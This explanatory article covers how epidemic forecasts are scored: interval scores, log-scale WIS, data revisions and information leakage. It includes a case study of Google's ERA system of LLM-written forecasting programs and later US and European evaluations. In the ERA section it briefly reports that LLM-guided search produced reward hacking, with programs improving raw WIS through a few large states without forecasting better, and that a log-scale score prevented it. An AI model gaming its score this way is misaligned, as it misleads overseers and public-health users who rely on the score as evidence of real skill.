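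A model can achieve good coverage by giving very wide intervals. nfidd's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a page of teaching material, scores the forecasts of hospital admissions that teams sent to the US Hub between November 2024 and July 2025. One reference model, from Carnegie Mellon University, bases its forecasts on admissions at the same time of year since 2022. Its 50% intervals contained 49% of the outcomes, and its 90% intervals contained 93%. For the Hub's ensemble, the figures were 56% and 91%, so the two had similar coverage. But the seasonal model's intervals were about three times as wide, which would have made them much less useful to a hospital.

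### The weighted interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. Take an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its score is

IS<sub>α</sub> = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which *y* falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. The score rises by 40 points for each case by which the observed count falls outside a 95% interval, and by 4 points for each case outside a 50% interval, because the count should fall outside the wider interval less often.

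The weighted interval score, or WIS, adds up the scores of all *K* intervals and the error of the median *m*. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the version that the Forecast Hub adopted:

WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + Σ (α<sub>*k*</sub>/2) × IS<sub>α*k*</sub>] / (*K* + ½)

The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in the interval score. Before the final division, each interval therefore adds 1 to the score for every case by which the outcome falls outside it, but only α/2 for every case of its width, which is 0.025 for a 95% interval.

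Suppose that two forecasts have a median of 100 and one 95% interval each, and that the outcome is 150. The median is off by 50, which adds 25 to both scores. If the interval runs from 80 to 130, its width of 50 adds 1.25 and the miss of 20 adds 20. The sum is 46.25, and dividing by 1.5 gives a WIS of 30.8. If the interval runs from 60 to 180, it contains the outcome, its width adds 3, and the WIS is 28 / 1.5, or 18.7. An outcome of 100 reverses the order:

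| 95% interval | WIS if the outcome is 150 | WIS if the outcome is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 130 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| 60 to 180 | 18.7 | 2.0 |

The narrow interval scores 1.2 points better than the wide one in an ordinary week and 12.2 points worse in a surprising one. If these were the only two outcomes, the wide interval would have the better average score when more than about 9% of weeks were surprising.

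The WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. It equals twice the average of the lopsided penalties that McDonald and colleagues used to fit their quantile autoregression, so that model was fitted and evaluated by the same criterion.

The calculation is the same with more intervals. The invented state forecast has a median of 11,500 cases and intervals at 50%, 80% and 95%. If the state then reports 16,000 cases, the WIS is about 2,230, of which about 440 comes from the widths of the intervals and 1,790 from predicting too few cases. A forecast of 11,500 with complete certainty would have scored 4,500, because the WIS of a single number is its absolute error.

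This breakdown helps explain a model's average score. In nfidd's table, the Hub ensemble's WIS of 41 consists of 20 points for width, 14 for predicting too few admissions and 7 for predicting too many. The seasonal model scored 130, with 66 points for width and 62 for predicting too many.

Earlier US influenza contests used the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. It requires a probability for every possible outcome, which a handful of quantiles doesn't provide. It can also rank forecasts differently from the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 to one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the outcome is 190, the first forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its greater spread makes 190 slightly more probable. The second gets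 the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to the corrected figures in Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*.

If these were forecasts of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second. Both are far too few, but the second is closer. Bracher and colleagues think that this sensitivity to distance suits public-health decisions, while the logarithmic score may be better where a single badly wrong forecast would have serious consequences.

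### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

A WIS of 41 can be judged good or bad only by comparison with another score. Relative WIS divides a model's average WIS by that of a reference forecast, usually the baseline, so a value of 0.8 means the model's average WIS is 20% lower than the reference's.

A model's average score and the baseline's have to cover the same weeks and places. Suppose the baseline scores 100 in each of eight quiet weeks and 1,000 in each of two turbulent ones. Model A skips the turbulent weeks and scores 110 in each of the others. Model B forecasts every week and scores 80 in each quiet week and 800 in each turbulent one. A's average is 110 and B's is 224, although B had the lower (better) score in every week they both forecast. Dividing each average by the baseline's over the same weeks gives 1.10 for A and 0.80 for B, which correctly ranks B first.

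Real tables have the same problem. In nfidd's table, the best average score, 7.6, belongs to a model from CDC's forecasting center that submitted forecasts in only 11 weeks, for at most 47 places and two of the four horizons. The worst, 1,315, is for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which predicted only the national total. Its 90% intervals contained every outcome, and its score is high mainly because national counts are large.

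Organizers can also compare each pair of models on the forecasts that both made. In the example, the ratio of A's score to B's is 110 / 80, or about 1.38. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, so the average model gets 1. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used an adjusted relative WIS in its monthly evaluation reports, along with a relative error for the medians and a check of calibration.

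No such adjustment can fully correct for teams that choose when to take part. nfidd mentions teams that submit nothing when they dislike their model's forecast or when the model fails to produce a stable fit. If a team skips the weeks that are hardest for its model, the model will look better than it is, even in pairwise comparisons, because those weeks are left out of all its comparisons.

Readers also need to know which reference a relative weighted interval score (WIS) uses. It can compare a model with the baseline, the average model or the ensemble, and a model that easily beats the baseline may lose to the ensemble.

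### Large places, peaks and the log scale

Even with complete submissions, the states and weeks with the most cases dominate an average WIS, because WIS is measured in cases. Suppose a model is 20% off in a state with 100,000 cases and 20% off in a state with 1,000. The errors are 20,000 and 200 cases, which average 10,100. A perfect forecast for the small state would lower that average by only 1%.

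In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) measured how scores rise with predicted counts, using case and death forecasts that teams sent to the European Hub between March 2021 and December 2022. For the ensemble's two-week case forecasts, the weighted interval score (WIS) grew roughly in proportion to the predicted count raised to the power 0.88, so a predicted count ten times as high came with a score about 7.5 times as high.

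Their remedy is to take the logarithm of every quantile and outcome before computing the WIS, so that the score measures relative error. A median of 100 with an outcome of 150 gives an error of log(1.5), or about 0.41, and so does a median of 10,000 with an outcome of 15,000.

Log-scale scoring also comes closer to measuring what an epidemic forecaster is trying to predict, which is the growth rate. If the forecast and the outcome start from the same count, the error on the log scale is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. On the raw scale, underestimating growth is penalized less than overestimating it by the same amount, because growth compounds. If the true weekly growth factor is 1.2, a forecaster who expects 1.1 misses by fewer cases after four weeks than one who expects 1.3. On the log scale, their errors are 0.35 and 0.32.

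Models that keep predicting growth after a peak score badly on the raw scale, because counts are high. The log scale penalizes them less, and it penalizes models that miss the start of a wave more. Bosse and colleagues compared seven European models and found that their order for any single forecast was much the same on both scales, but changed considerably when they averaged the scores over countries and weeks. ILM-EKF, a model that tended to overshoot, ranked higher on the log scale, and the Hub's ensemble ranked first on both.

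Small counts cause problems when forecasts are scored on the log scale. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every predicted and observed count. With that offset, predicting 2 cases when 5 occur gives about the same error as predicting 10,000 when 20,000 occur, although chance alone can easily turn 2 cases into 5. An offset of 10 reduces the first error from 0.69 to 0.22 and leaves the second almost unchanged. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest countries had the most influence on the overall result.

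If evaluators compute the WIS first and then take its logarithm, the score is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this mistake favored overconfident models. Dividing each score by the count that later occurred can cause similar problems.

Raw and log-scale scores suit different purposes. Bracher and colleagues defended the influence of high counts on raw scores because it draws attention to the situations that matter most for public health. Raw scores are more useful to a hospital system short of beds, where the number of patients matters, while log-scale scores help a health department watching for the next wave see which models detect growth when counts are still low. Bosse and colleagues recommend using log-scale scores alongside raw ones.

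### Which count is the true one

Scoring a forecast on either scale requires an observed value, and a revised series has several for the same date. The evaluator can use the first release, the value after a fixed delay, or the latest version at the time of the evaluation as a substitute for a final figure.

Suppose one forecaster predicts 10,000 cases and another predicts 7,000. The health department first publishes 7,000, revises that to 9,500 a month later and eventually settles on 10,000. The higher forecast is 43% too high against the first release, which the lower one matches exactly. The lower forecast is 30% too low against the final count. One forecaster may have been predicting the first release and the other the final count, so a forecast hub has to say in advance which version it will use for scoring.

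The first published figure is available immediately and never changes, but scoring forecasts against it rewards forecasters for predicting delays at the health department. It can still be the right target if decisions depend on it, as they did in Germany when officials applied their thresholds to the first published hospitalization figure. The final figure reflects the epidemic better, but it may take months to settle, and an audit can change it again.

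Many evaluators score forecasts for the whole period against a single version of the data. nfidd used the data as they stood on 9 July 2025. By then the health authorities had had more than seven months to correct the counts for November 2024, but only a few days to correct those for early July. Scoring each week against the data available after a fixed delay gives every week the same time for corrections, but leaves out reports that arrive later. The choice can affect rankings. In the German nowcasting comparison of 2021–22, the Ilmenau model lost its lead when a fixed delay was used.

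Some evaluators remove suspicious counts. Bosse and colleagues excluded negative counts and observations that the European Hub had marked as anomalies. On average, this removed about 12 of 92 weeks per country, or 13%. Excluding such data seems fair to forecasters, who can hardly predict when a batch of old cases will be reported. But the remaining scores measure performance on a cleaner series than the one officials saw each week.

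The choice of scoring data also matters for variant forecasts, because laboratories may reassign a virus sample to a different variant group as classifications change. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) compares the data modelers had when they submitted their estimates with the data available at evaluation.

### How a test on past data leaks information

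A test of how a model would have performed at the time can score its forecasts against final data, but the test is valid only if the forecasts were made from information available on the forecast date. Using later information to make them is called information leakage.

The simplest model predicts that next week's case count will equal the latest one. For example, a health department might first report 7,000 cases for the latest week and later correct this to 10,000. If the final count for the following week is 10,500, the model's real-time forecast of 7,000 is off by 3,500. Tested on the corrected series, the same model predicts 10,000 and is off by 500. The error is one-seventh as large only because the test uses a correction that was not available in real time.

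When forecasts are tested on corrected data, the newest count causes most of the problem because it is revised the most and forecasts start from it. This leakage of later data also affects the choice of model. Researchers who tune a model on corrected data will tend to pick a version that follows the latest count closely and gives narrow intervals. With provisional data, that version's forecasts would be wrong and its intervals too narrow. Inputs that are heavily revised after publication gain the most apparent accuracy from a test on final data, as one of McDonald and colleagues' symptom measures did.

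In a fair test, researchers use archived data and give the model only the version that was available on each forecast date, both for training and as the starting point of the forecast. They should also settle the model's design before they look at the test period. Even careful researchers rarely manage this entirely, because people who design a model in 2026 know how the winter of 2025 went.

If every model in a test uses the same final, corrected data, the scores will be too good, but a comparison between the models may still be informative. The comparison is much less informative when one model uses the corrected data and another forecast in real time.

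### Google's ERA and the season of 2024–25

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison in a prominent test of AI-written forecasting programs. The paper, by researchers at Google, describes a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) and appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

In ERA, a large language model writes a program for a task with a measurable score, and the system runs and scores the program. A search procedure then picks one of the programs written so far for the language model to rewrite. It balances programs that scored well against those it has explored little, so it can return to an earlier idea when a promising one stops improving. For COVID-19 admissions, programs were scored by the weighted interval score (WIS), and each run produced about 2,000 of them.

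The test imitated the Hub's task for the 2024–25 season. The programs predicted weekly admissions in 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico for the current week and the next three, giving 23 quantiles for each prediction. They could use only past admissions and population figures. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program that did best over the preceding six weeks, and the researchers used it for the next forecasts. The resulting model had an average WIS of 26, about a tenth below the CDC ensemble's 29, and it beat the ensemble in most of the 52 places.

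The teams in the ensemble submitted their forecasts in real time, on Wednesdays during the winter, using preliminary data. ERA's programs used the admissions data for the entire season as they stood on 1 May 2025. Aygün and colleagues disclose this in their methods section and add that they ignored possible differences from the data available on each forecast date. An ERA forecast dated early January was therefore based on figures that included almost four months of corrections. The six weeks of data that the search used to choose its programs came from the same corrected series.

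Aygün and colleagues also report 14 ERA-written strategies that beat the ensemble. One imitates an existing Hub model, ten are hybrids of two such models, and three are based on ideas from other AI systems. The comparison covers only three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. Three dates, four horizons and 52 places give 624 forecasts, but these are far from independent because the numbers in different states tend to rise and fall together. The researchers had also tried dozens of strategies, so some could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

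In a related experiment, ERA wrote versions of eight Hub models from short public descriptions, and six scored better than the originals. The originals had run on preliminary data, so even an exact copy might have scored better. ERA's code may also have been an improvement.

The referees' reports suggest why peer review missed the problem. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee discussed the COVID-19 test in detail and worried that the system might have been lucky, because in some periods predicting a low, constant value with little uncertainty can greatly improve the score. The referee asked for plots of the predictions, the dates of the test periods and a clearer separation of validation from testing. None of the five questions in the referee's first list concerned data revisions. Two other referees wrote that the applied fields, or public health in particular, lay outside their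 expertise.

After seeing the plots, the same referee thought the clearest advantage of the ERA programs was their narrower intervals, which still usually contained the outcome. A better model would produce such intervals, but an ordinary model might too if someone had already corrected its starting figures.

Aygün and colleagues also make other comparisons that do not depend on the real-time ensemble. On an influenza forecasting task, they compared ERA's search with taking the best of many programs that the same language model wrote independently. The search lowered the validation score from 106.6 to 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92.4 to 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both methods used the same task and score, so this is better evidence that the search improves programs, but it doesn't show that the programs would forecast well from preliminary data.

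### The re-analysis

In August 2026, Bracher and Funk published a re-analysis of the ERA result. They grouped forecasts by how much the newest figure available at the time was later revised, then compared ERA with the CDC ensemble in each group. The two performed equally well when the figure hardly changed, but ERA had a 31% advantage when it changed by more than a quarter. They conclude that leakage accounts for the gain reported in the Nature paper.

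If ERA led because it modelled the epidemic better, it should have kept at least part of its lead in places with reliable first figures. It led where the corrections were large, as we would expect of a model that gains from corrected data. Revisions of more than a quarter affected only 18% of state-week combinations, but these could still explain ERA's overall lead. If they had accounted for a third of the ensemble's total WIS, a 31% advantage there would have made ERA's average WIS about 10% lower than the ensemble's, even with no advantage elsewhere.

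This evidence is indirect, since heavily revised weeks may differ from others in more than their revisions. Many fell in the holiday season, when admissions are also harder to predict. Rerunning ERA's search on the weekly data versions would measure the leak more directly. Still, the re-analysis removes the support for the claim that ERA would have beaten the ensemble that winter. The remaining, more modest result is that automatically written programs roughly matched a combination of expert models when both had nearly the same starting figures, though the test took place after the season had ended.

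Google's researchers do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already entered the system in a test where it could not benefit from corrected data.

### The real-time test of 2025–26

Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts to CDC's hub in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 hub later that year (Google Research, 2026). It also took part in a new RSV hub. A team forecasting in real time must submit before the outcome occurs and can use only the data published by then, so later revisions cannot affect its forecasts.

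Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of the system's models consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, set the CDC ensembles' relative WIS to 1 and show that Google's forecasts had the best average over the season for each virus. These results are much stronger evidence than the test on 2024–25, because they compare forecasts that all the teams made under the same conditions.

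Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is a consultant on the Google project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. Google Research disclosed his consulting role in April. The connection matters less than it would if the result depended on his judgment, because the hubs' forecasts are public and other researchers can recompute the scores. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and Google relied on its own analysis.

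The real-time success does not validate the earlier result, because the system had changed. It now combined several generated models, and an automated judge checked whether each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues also found that a log-scale score prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without forecasting better. Raw WIS allows this because a program can greatly improve its score through a few large states while neglecting the rest.

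The test also covers only one respiratory season, and Google joined the COVID-19 hub after its year-round forecasting had begun. "Matched or outperformed" is a weaker claim than a 10% lead. The leaderboard that Google Research showed in April ranked models by weighted interval score (WIS) on the log scale, where Vermont can count for about as much as California. Ranking first on that leaderboard therefore cannot confirm the margin in the Nature paper, which was measured in numbers of patients.

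## How well the case forecasts did

In the largest evaluation of COVID-19 case forecasts, Lopez and colleagues assessed those that teams sent to the US Forecast Hub between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. The evaluators, many of whom had built the models they were assessing, found that the forecasts were least reliable when case counts were changing fastest.

### Which models beat the baseline

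In that period, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million case forecasts. Lopez and colleagues kept a team's forecasts only if, in at least half of the weeks, the team had submitted all seven quantiles for each of the next four weeks. For the state comparison, a team also had to cover at least 50 states and territories (counting Washington, D.C.), and for the county comparison, at least 75% of counties. About 9.7 million forecasts met these criteria.

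The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. About 97% of them are for counties, and only 5,136 are for the whole country. All of them cover the same year and a half, when a few large waves hit many places at once.

Lopez and colleagues compared each model with the Hub's baseline, which repeats the latest count. Only seven of 22 models had a better relative WIS than the baseline for states and territories. At the national level, 11 did, or about half. They write in their abstract that most forecasts beat the baseline, which the counts for states and territories don't support, and in their discussion that few teams did.

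Six models beat the baseline at both levels. Two of these, the Hub's own ensemble and LNQ-ens1, combined several models and were the only two that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory they covered. LNQ-ens1 had the best results by most measures. Its makers combined three machine-learning models and chose the weights by hand each week, based on how each had done the week before. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from the weighting, one of the three models or the data.

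LNQ-ens1 also stopped in June 2021, so it did not forecast the Delta or Omicron waves. Relative WIS partly adjusts for missing forecasts, but the coverage figures do not.

### Intervals that were too narrow

LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained the later count at least 90% of the time for the nation, the states and the counties alike. The lowest coverage for any model was 23%. The 50% intervals should have contained the later count about half the time, but no model's coverage exceeded 36% at any level.

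Coverage also fell at longer horizons. Reich and colleagues examined the Hub ensemble's state forecasts up to late summer 2021. One week ahead, the 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Three and four weeks ahead, coverage for cases was below 80%.

An average coverage of 80% understates the problem because the misses came in clusters. If an ensemble covers 95% of states in eight weeks out of ten and 20% in the other two, its average is 80%. A health department could have trusted it for two months, then found it useless for two weeks, probably the two that mattered most. Reich and colleagues found this kind of pattern. Coverage for cases stayed below 50% for several weeks in a row, in more than one wave, after months in which even the long-range forecasts had looked accurate.

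Lopez and colleagues found coverage below 50% during the rises of winter 2020, Delta and Omicron. In November 2020, coverage was below 50% even for the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts, although one week was the easiest horizon and the ensemble was usually among the most reliable models. National forecasts made in January 2021 missed a large fall, and those made in December 2021 missed a large rise. In both sets of forecasts, the 95% interval contained the reported count only for the first week ahead.

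The forecasts did worst early in the Omicron wave. The last set of ensemble forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, had the highest WIS of the period for the nation, the states and the large counties. In most places, the reported counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon, even one week ahead.

### Too low in rises, too high in falls

To see when the forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number, *R*, to divide each state's epidemic into four phases. A week was "increasing" if *R* was above 1 with 90% probability and "decreasing" if it was below 1 with 90% probability. The uncertain weeks between a rise and a fall formed a peak, and those between a fall and a rise formed a nadir, or low point. They then regressed each team's scores on the phase, the horizon and the number of cases. They included the number of cases because WIS grows with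 it, which would otherwise make every peak look like a failure.

Most teams' forecasts were least accurate when cases were rising, generally predicting too few, and next least accurate when cases were falling, generally predicting too many. During the big waves, the ensemble forecast often showed that a rise or fall was possible or probable, but the actual change was much steeper than predicted.

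A hypothetical wave shows how such errors arise. Its weekly case counts are 10,000, 11,000, 14,000, 20,000, 26,000, 24,000, 17,000 and 12,000. Two forecasters each predict cases two weeks ahead. One assumes that cases will stay at the latest weekly count, and the other assumes that they will keep changing by the latest weekly growth factor.

| Forecast made after week | Actual cases two weeks later | Repeating the count | Repeating the growth factor |
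|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 11,000 (45% too low) | 13,300 (33% too low) |
| 3 | 26,000 | 14,000 (46% too low) | 22,700 (13% too low) |
| 4 | 24,000 | 20,000 (17% too low) | 40,800 (70% too high) |
| 5 | 17,000 | 26,000 (53% too high) | 43,900 (158% too high) |
| 6 | 12,000 | 24,000 (100% too high) | 20,400 (70% too high) |

The second forecaster follows the trend but is still too low at first because growth is speeding up. The worst error comes from the forecast made in the peak week, when the latest growth factor is already out of date. The forecast *for* the peak week, made two weeks earlier, is too low. This may be why Lopez and colleagues, who grouped forecasts by the week being predicted, also found most teams too low at peaks, while other studies describe forecasters overshooting them.

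Lopez and colleagues also checked whether teams predicted the right direction. They counted a forecast as predicting an increase if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count, which means giving an increase at least a 75% chance. After a week with 10,000 cases, an interval of 10,200 to 13,000 would qualify. Most forecasts gave no clear direction. When teams did predict one, they recognized the trend but expected it to last too long. They predicted increases most often for weeks that turned out to be part of a peak, and less often for weeks when cases were actually increasing. They commonly predicted decreases while cases were falling, but also in nadirs, when the fall was over.

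The baseline beat most teams both when cases were rising and when they were falling, although it should be easiest to beat in those phases because it never predicts a rise or a fall. Lopez and colleagues attribute this solely to its wider intervals. A team with a more accurate median could still score worse than the baseline if its intervals were too narrow. Only LNQ-ens1 and the Hub's ensemble scored better than the baseline in all four phases, and the ensemble's intervals were also too narrow.

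### States and counties

The smaller the place, the less most models improved on the baseline. Lopez and colleagues sorted the counties into five groups by population, the smallest with fewer than about 9,000 people and the largest with more than about 93,000. For most models, relative WIS was worse in small counties, although the researchers had expected these to be easier to forecast because many reported few cases or none. LANL-GrowthRate, a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory, did better than the baseline for the nation and the states but worse in the smaller counties. The Hub's ensemble was an exception, with about the same relative WIS everywhere.

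Chance is the likely reason. Chance alone typically moves a weekly count by four or five, or more than 20%, in a county where 20 cases are expected, but by only about 100, or 1%, in a state where 10,000 are expected. Real counts vary more than this because infections and reports come in clusters. No model can predict this part of the change, so in a small county, estimating growth well improves a forecast less relative to the baseline, and a narrow interval does more harm.

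### Whether revisions explain the errors

Health departments later revised many of the counts that forecasters had worked from. Lopez and colleagues compared the counts as first reported with the data version of 2 April 2022, and found that at least one day's count differed in 721 of 4,241 state-weeks (17%). When they refitted their regressions without these state-weeks, the results were essentially unchanged. Leaving out weeks with suspicious jumps, and the week after each jump, also made little difference.

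So revisions to the counts used for scoring do not explain the poor scores when cases were rising or falling. But this check can't show how much revisions harmed the forecasts. It removed forecasts for weeks whose counts later changed, but kept forecasts for unrevised weeks even if they started from a wrong count. It also treated a correction of one case the same as a correction of a thousand, and it could not detect the effect of late test results, which usually entered the Hub's series as new cases in a later week.

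A direct test of how revisions affect forecasts would run the same model on both the provisional and the corrected data. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a review of the US winter season of 2024–25, includes such a test for hospital admissions. The model predicted admissions from earlier admissions and emergency department visits. Its influenza forecasts improved by about 20% when it used the latest version of the data instead of the version available at the time. Its COVID-19 forecasts scored about the same either way, which surprised the forecasters. They had also tried substituting corrected values for the newest figures, which made the influenza forecasts worse and was as likely to hurt the COVID-19 forecasts as to help them.

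This result seems to conflict with the re-analysis of Google's AI-written models, which had a large advantage over the real-time ensemble where the starting figures were later revised heavily. Both findings could be right, because heavy revisions affected a minority of states and weeks, and Google's system had also selected its programs using corrected data, whereas Delphi changed only the data version. How much data revisions harm forecasts depends on the disease, the model and the season. Nobody has published a comparable test for the case forecasts of 2020–21.

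### The contrast with deaths

The same Hub, with many of the same teams, forecast deaths much better than cases. In Reich and colleagues' analysis, the ensemble's 95% intervals four weeks ahead contained 88% of outcomes for deaths, compared with less than 80% for cases. Deaths were the only target without long runs of coverage below 50%. The ensemble also beat the baseline for deaths in nearly every week, and its advantage grew at longer horizons. For cases and admissions, the advantage shrank at longer horizons, and the ensemble did worse than the baseline in several weeks of the Delta wave.

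The death forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they went, but the baseline became less accurate faster, so the forecasts looked better by comparison. The teams could estimate roughly where deaths were heading from recent cases, which the baseline didn't use.

Lopez and colleagues also found that most teams beat the baseline for deaths but not for cases in the states. The researchers point to forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which also did well and used local case reports as an input.

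### Europe

The European Hub collected forecasts for 32 countries and found a similar contrast. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers the year from 8 March 2021, which included the Delta and Omicron waves. The table gives the ensemble's relative WIS in the median country.

| Target | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
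| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The case ensemble did clearly better than the baseline one week ahead, but had lost most of that advantage at four weeks ahead. Its prediction intervals were about right one week ahead and increasingly too narrow at longer horizons, while the 95% intervals for deaths remained reliable at all four horizons. The typical individual model was slightly worse than the baseline, with a median relative WIS of 1.04 over both targets and all horizons. The ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

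These figures probably make the forecasts look slightly better than they were, because the researchers left out any week whose count later changed by more than 5%, and the week after it. But the Hub combined the models by averaging them until late July 2021, and a few extreme forecasts distorted some of those averages. When the researchers recalculated the whole year using one method throughout, a plain average of the case models was 12% worse than the baseline four weeks ahead, while a median was 22% better. Some of the weakness at long horizons therefore came from how the Hub combined the models.

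The European researchers add two reasons for the difference between case and death forecasts. One infection leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast for three or four weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay the same through several rounds of infection. Deaths follow infection after widely varying delays, so the deaths from a sudden jump in infections are spread over many weeks, which makes the death series smoother.

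Forecasts did better in quieter periods. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluates 15 models from January to April 2021, when restrictions in both countries were fairly stable. Many beat a simple baseline for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. The models had trouble predicting the rebound in cases in March, as the Alpha variant spread.

### People made the same mistakes

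Most models extend the recent past by a formula, whereas people can read the news, so one might expect people to forecast turning points better. For *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts from 90 participants in a British tournament that ran for 13 weeks, from 24 May to 16 August 2021. Cases rose steeply as Delta spread, peaked on 17 July, fell and then rose again. Participants had plenty of news to consider, including the end of the European football championship shortly before the peak and the end of England's last restrictions two days after it.

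The combined human forecast and the European Hub's ensemble were both too low during the early rise, overshot the peak, and were far too high for the next three weeks. Two weeks ahead, the 90% intervals of each contained the reported count in nine of 13 weeks (69%).

Whether the human forecast or the Hub's did better depends on the scale. Two weeks ahead, the human forecast's WIS was 5% worse than the Hub's when measured in cases. On the log scale, which gives more weight to the early rise, it was 9% better. The Hub's forecasts tended to be lower, which improved their scores after the peak but worsened them before it. A single forecast, made on 19 July for the end of the month, had a large influence on the scores in cases. Thirteen weeks of forecasts and one peak are too few to establish that either method is better. The human forecast was also one of about nine that went into the Hub's ensemble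 for the UK, so the two were not fully separate.

For cases, the 90% intervals from the 21 participants who called themselves experts covered ten of the 13 outcomes, while those from the other participants covered seven. The combined forecast from all participants scored better than that of either group. Most participants submitted only once, and the researchers made 22% of the forecasts.

The tournament also let participants predict *R*, which a renewal model converted into forecasts of cases and deaths. For cases, these forecasts did about as well as direct forecasts on the log scale, though they overshot the peak by more. For deaths, their WIS was about twice the Hub's. Participants could not see the deaths that their *R* implied or change the share of cases that the model assumed would be fatal. The actual share was shifting at the time because vaccination protected people better against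 death than against infection. After cases peaked in July, all the forecasts showed deaths falling, but deaths kept rising.

### Later forecasts of cases and admissions

These results come from 2020, 2021 and early 2022. Since then, epidemics have been calmer and forecasters in the United States have had a different target. The New Zealand program of 2025 still forecast cases, though it covered only one model in one small country over one winter. Its intervals were too wide rather than too narrow. Plank and colleagues found that the forecasts missed the early rise but were reasonable for most of the rest of the season, apart from a few rounds that ran consistently too high or too low.

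For US hospital admissions, Delphi scored forecasts made on 26 dates between November 2024 and May 2025. The Hub's ensemble had the best average WIS of the models that took part regularly, at 35.2. A model from the University of Massachusetts came next with 37.8, and Delphi's own entry scored 44.8. (The same ensemble's average is 29 in the evaluation by Aygün and colleagues and 41 in the one by nfidd, because the three cover different sets of forecasts. Such averages are comparable only within one evaluation.)

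For most teams, the 50% intervals contained between 40% and 60% of the observed values, far better coverage than the case forecasts of 2020–21 had. The 95% intervals were again too narrow overall, though less so than for influenza. Forecasts scored worst around the peak, when hardly any were close. The season was in some respects easy to forecast, since many states had only a weak winter wave and some had none.

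Delphi's entry did badly mainly because of its first few weeks. At first it averaged a straight-line trend with the typical level for the time of year, and the 2024–25 wave started later than those of earlier years. After the season, Delphi found that another of its models would have beaten the ensemble on every measure. That model combined recent admissions with emergency department visits and was trained only on the same part of earlier seasons. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation*, the emergency visit data improved the model's score more than Google symptom searches or wastewater data did. However, Delphi chose this model after seeing the results, so its lead is weaker evidence than the ensemble's record. CDC still warned in October 2026 that the ensemble "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

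In the most recent evaluation, *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) examine the 14-day forecasts of daily COVID-19 admissions that the UK Health Security Agency sent to health officials and hospital managers each week. The 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the later figures, both nationally and in smaller areas. Admissions changed little that winter, which Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge made accurate forecasts easier.

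Combining models brought little benefit for forecasts of the case numbers themselves. The ensemble's average score, adjusted for population, was about 2% worse than the average of the individual models. The abstract reports a 2% improvement, but this contradicts the scores in the results. After the season, Kennedy and colleagues also reran the models in every possible group of three. For COVID-19, these groups scored much better on average than the ensemble that officials had received, but the reruns used settings that the team had reached only by the end of the season.

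The agency also gave users forecasts of whether admissions would increase, decrease or stay stable, where "stable" meant a change of less than 20% over two weeks. The direction rated most likely for England as a whole was right 56% of the time. For the seven regions it was right 33% of the time, and for local health areas 35%, about as often as random guessing among the three options. The ensemble's worst scores for direction came when admissions were stable but its forecast probability of stability was low. Late data can't be the main reason for these errors, because revisions changed the COVID-19 figures by only 1.3% on average.

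## Why the pattern shifts

German cases stopped rising in November 2020, just after the country began a partial lockdown and tightened its criteria for testing. Forecasters could not tell from the case counts alone how much of the change came from fewer infections and how much from fewer tests. Both are pattern shifts, meaning changes that make relationships learned from earlier data misleading, but each requires a different forecast.

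Suppose a state reports 10,000 cases while infections are growing by 20% a week, and then reports 9,000 the next week. If a new testing rule has permanently removed a quarter of the reports, growth resumes from the lower level and the state reports about 15,600 cases in the fourth week. If transmission has fallen so far that infections now shrink by 10% a week, it reports about 6,600. In general,

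growth factor of cases = growth factor of infections × (share reported this week / share reported last week)

A case series gives only the left side of this equation.

### What makes transmission change

The reproduction number can be written as a product of four factors:

*R*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) × *P*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × *F*(*t*)

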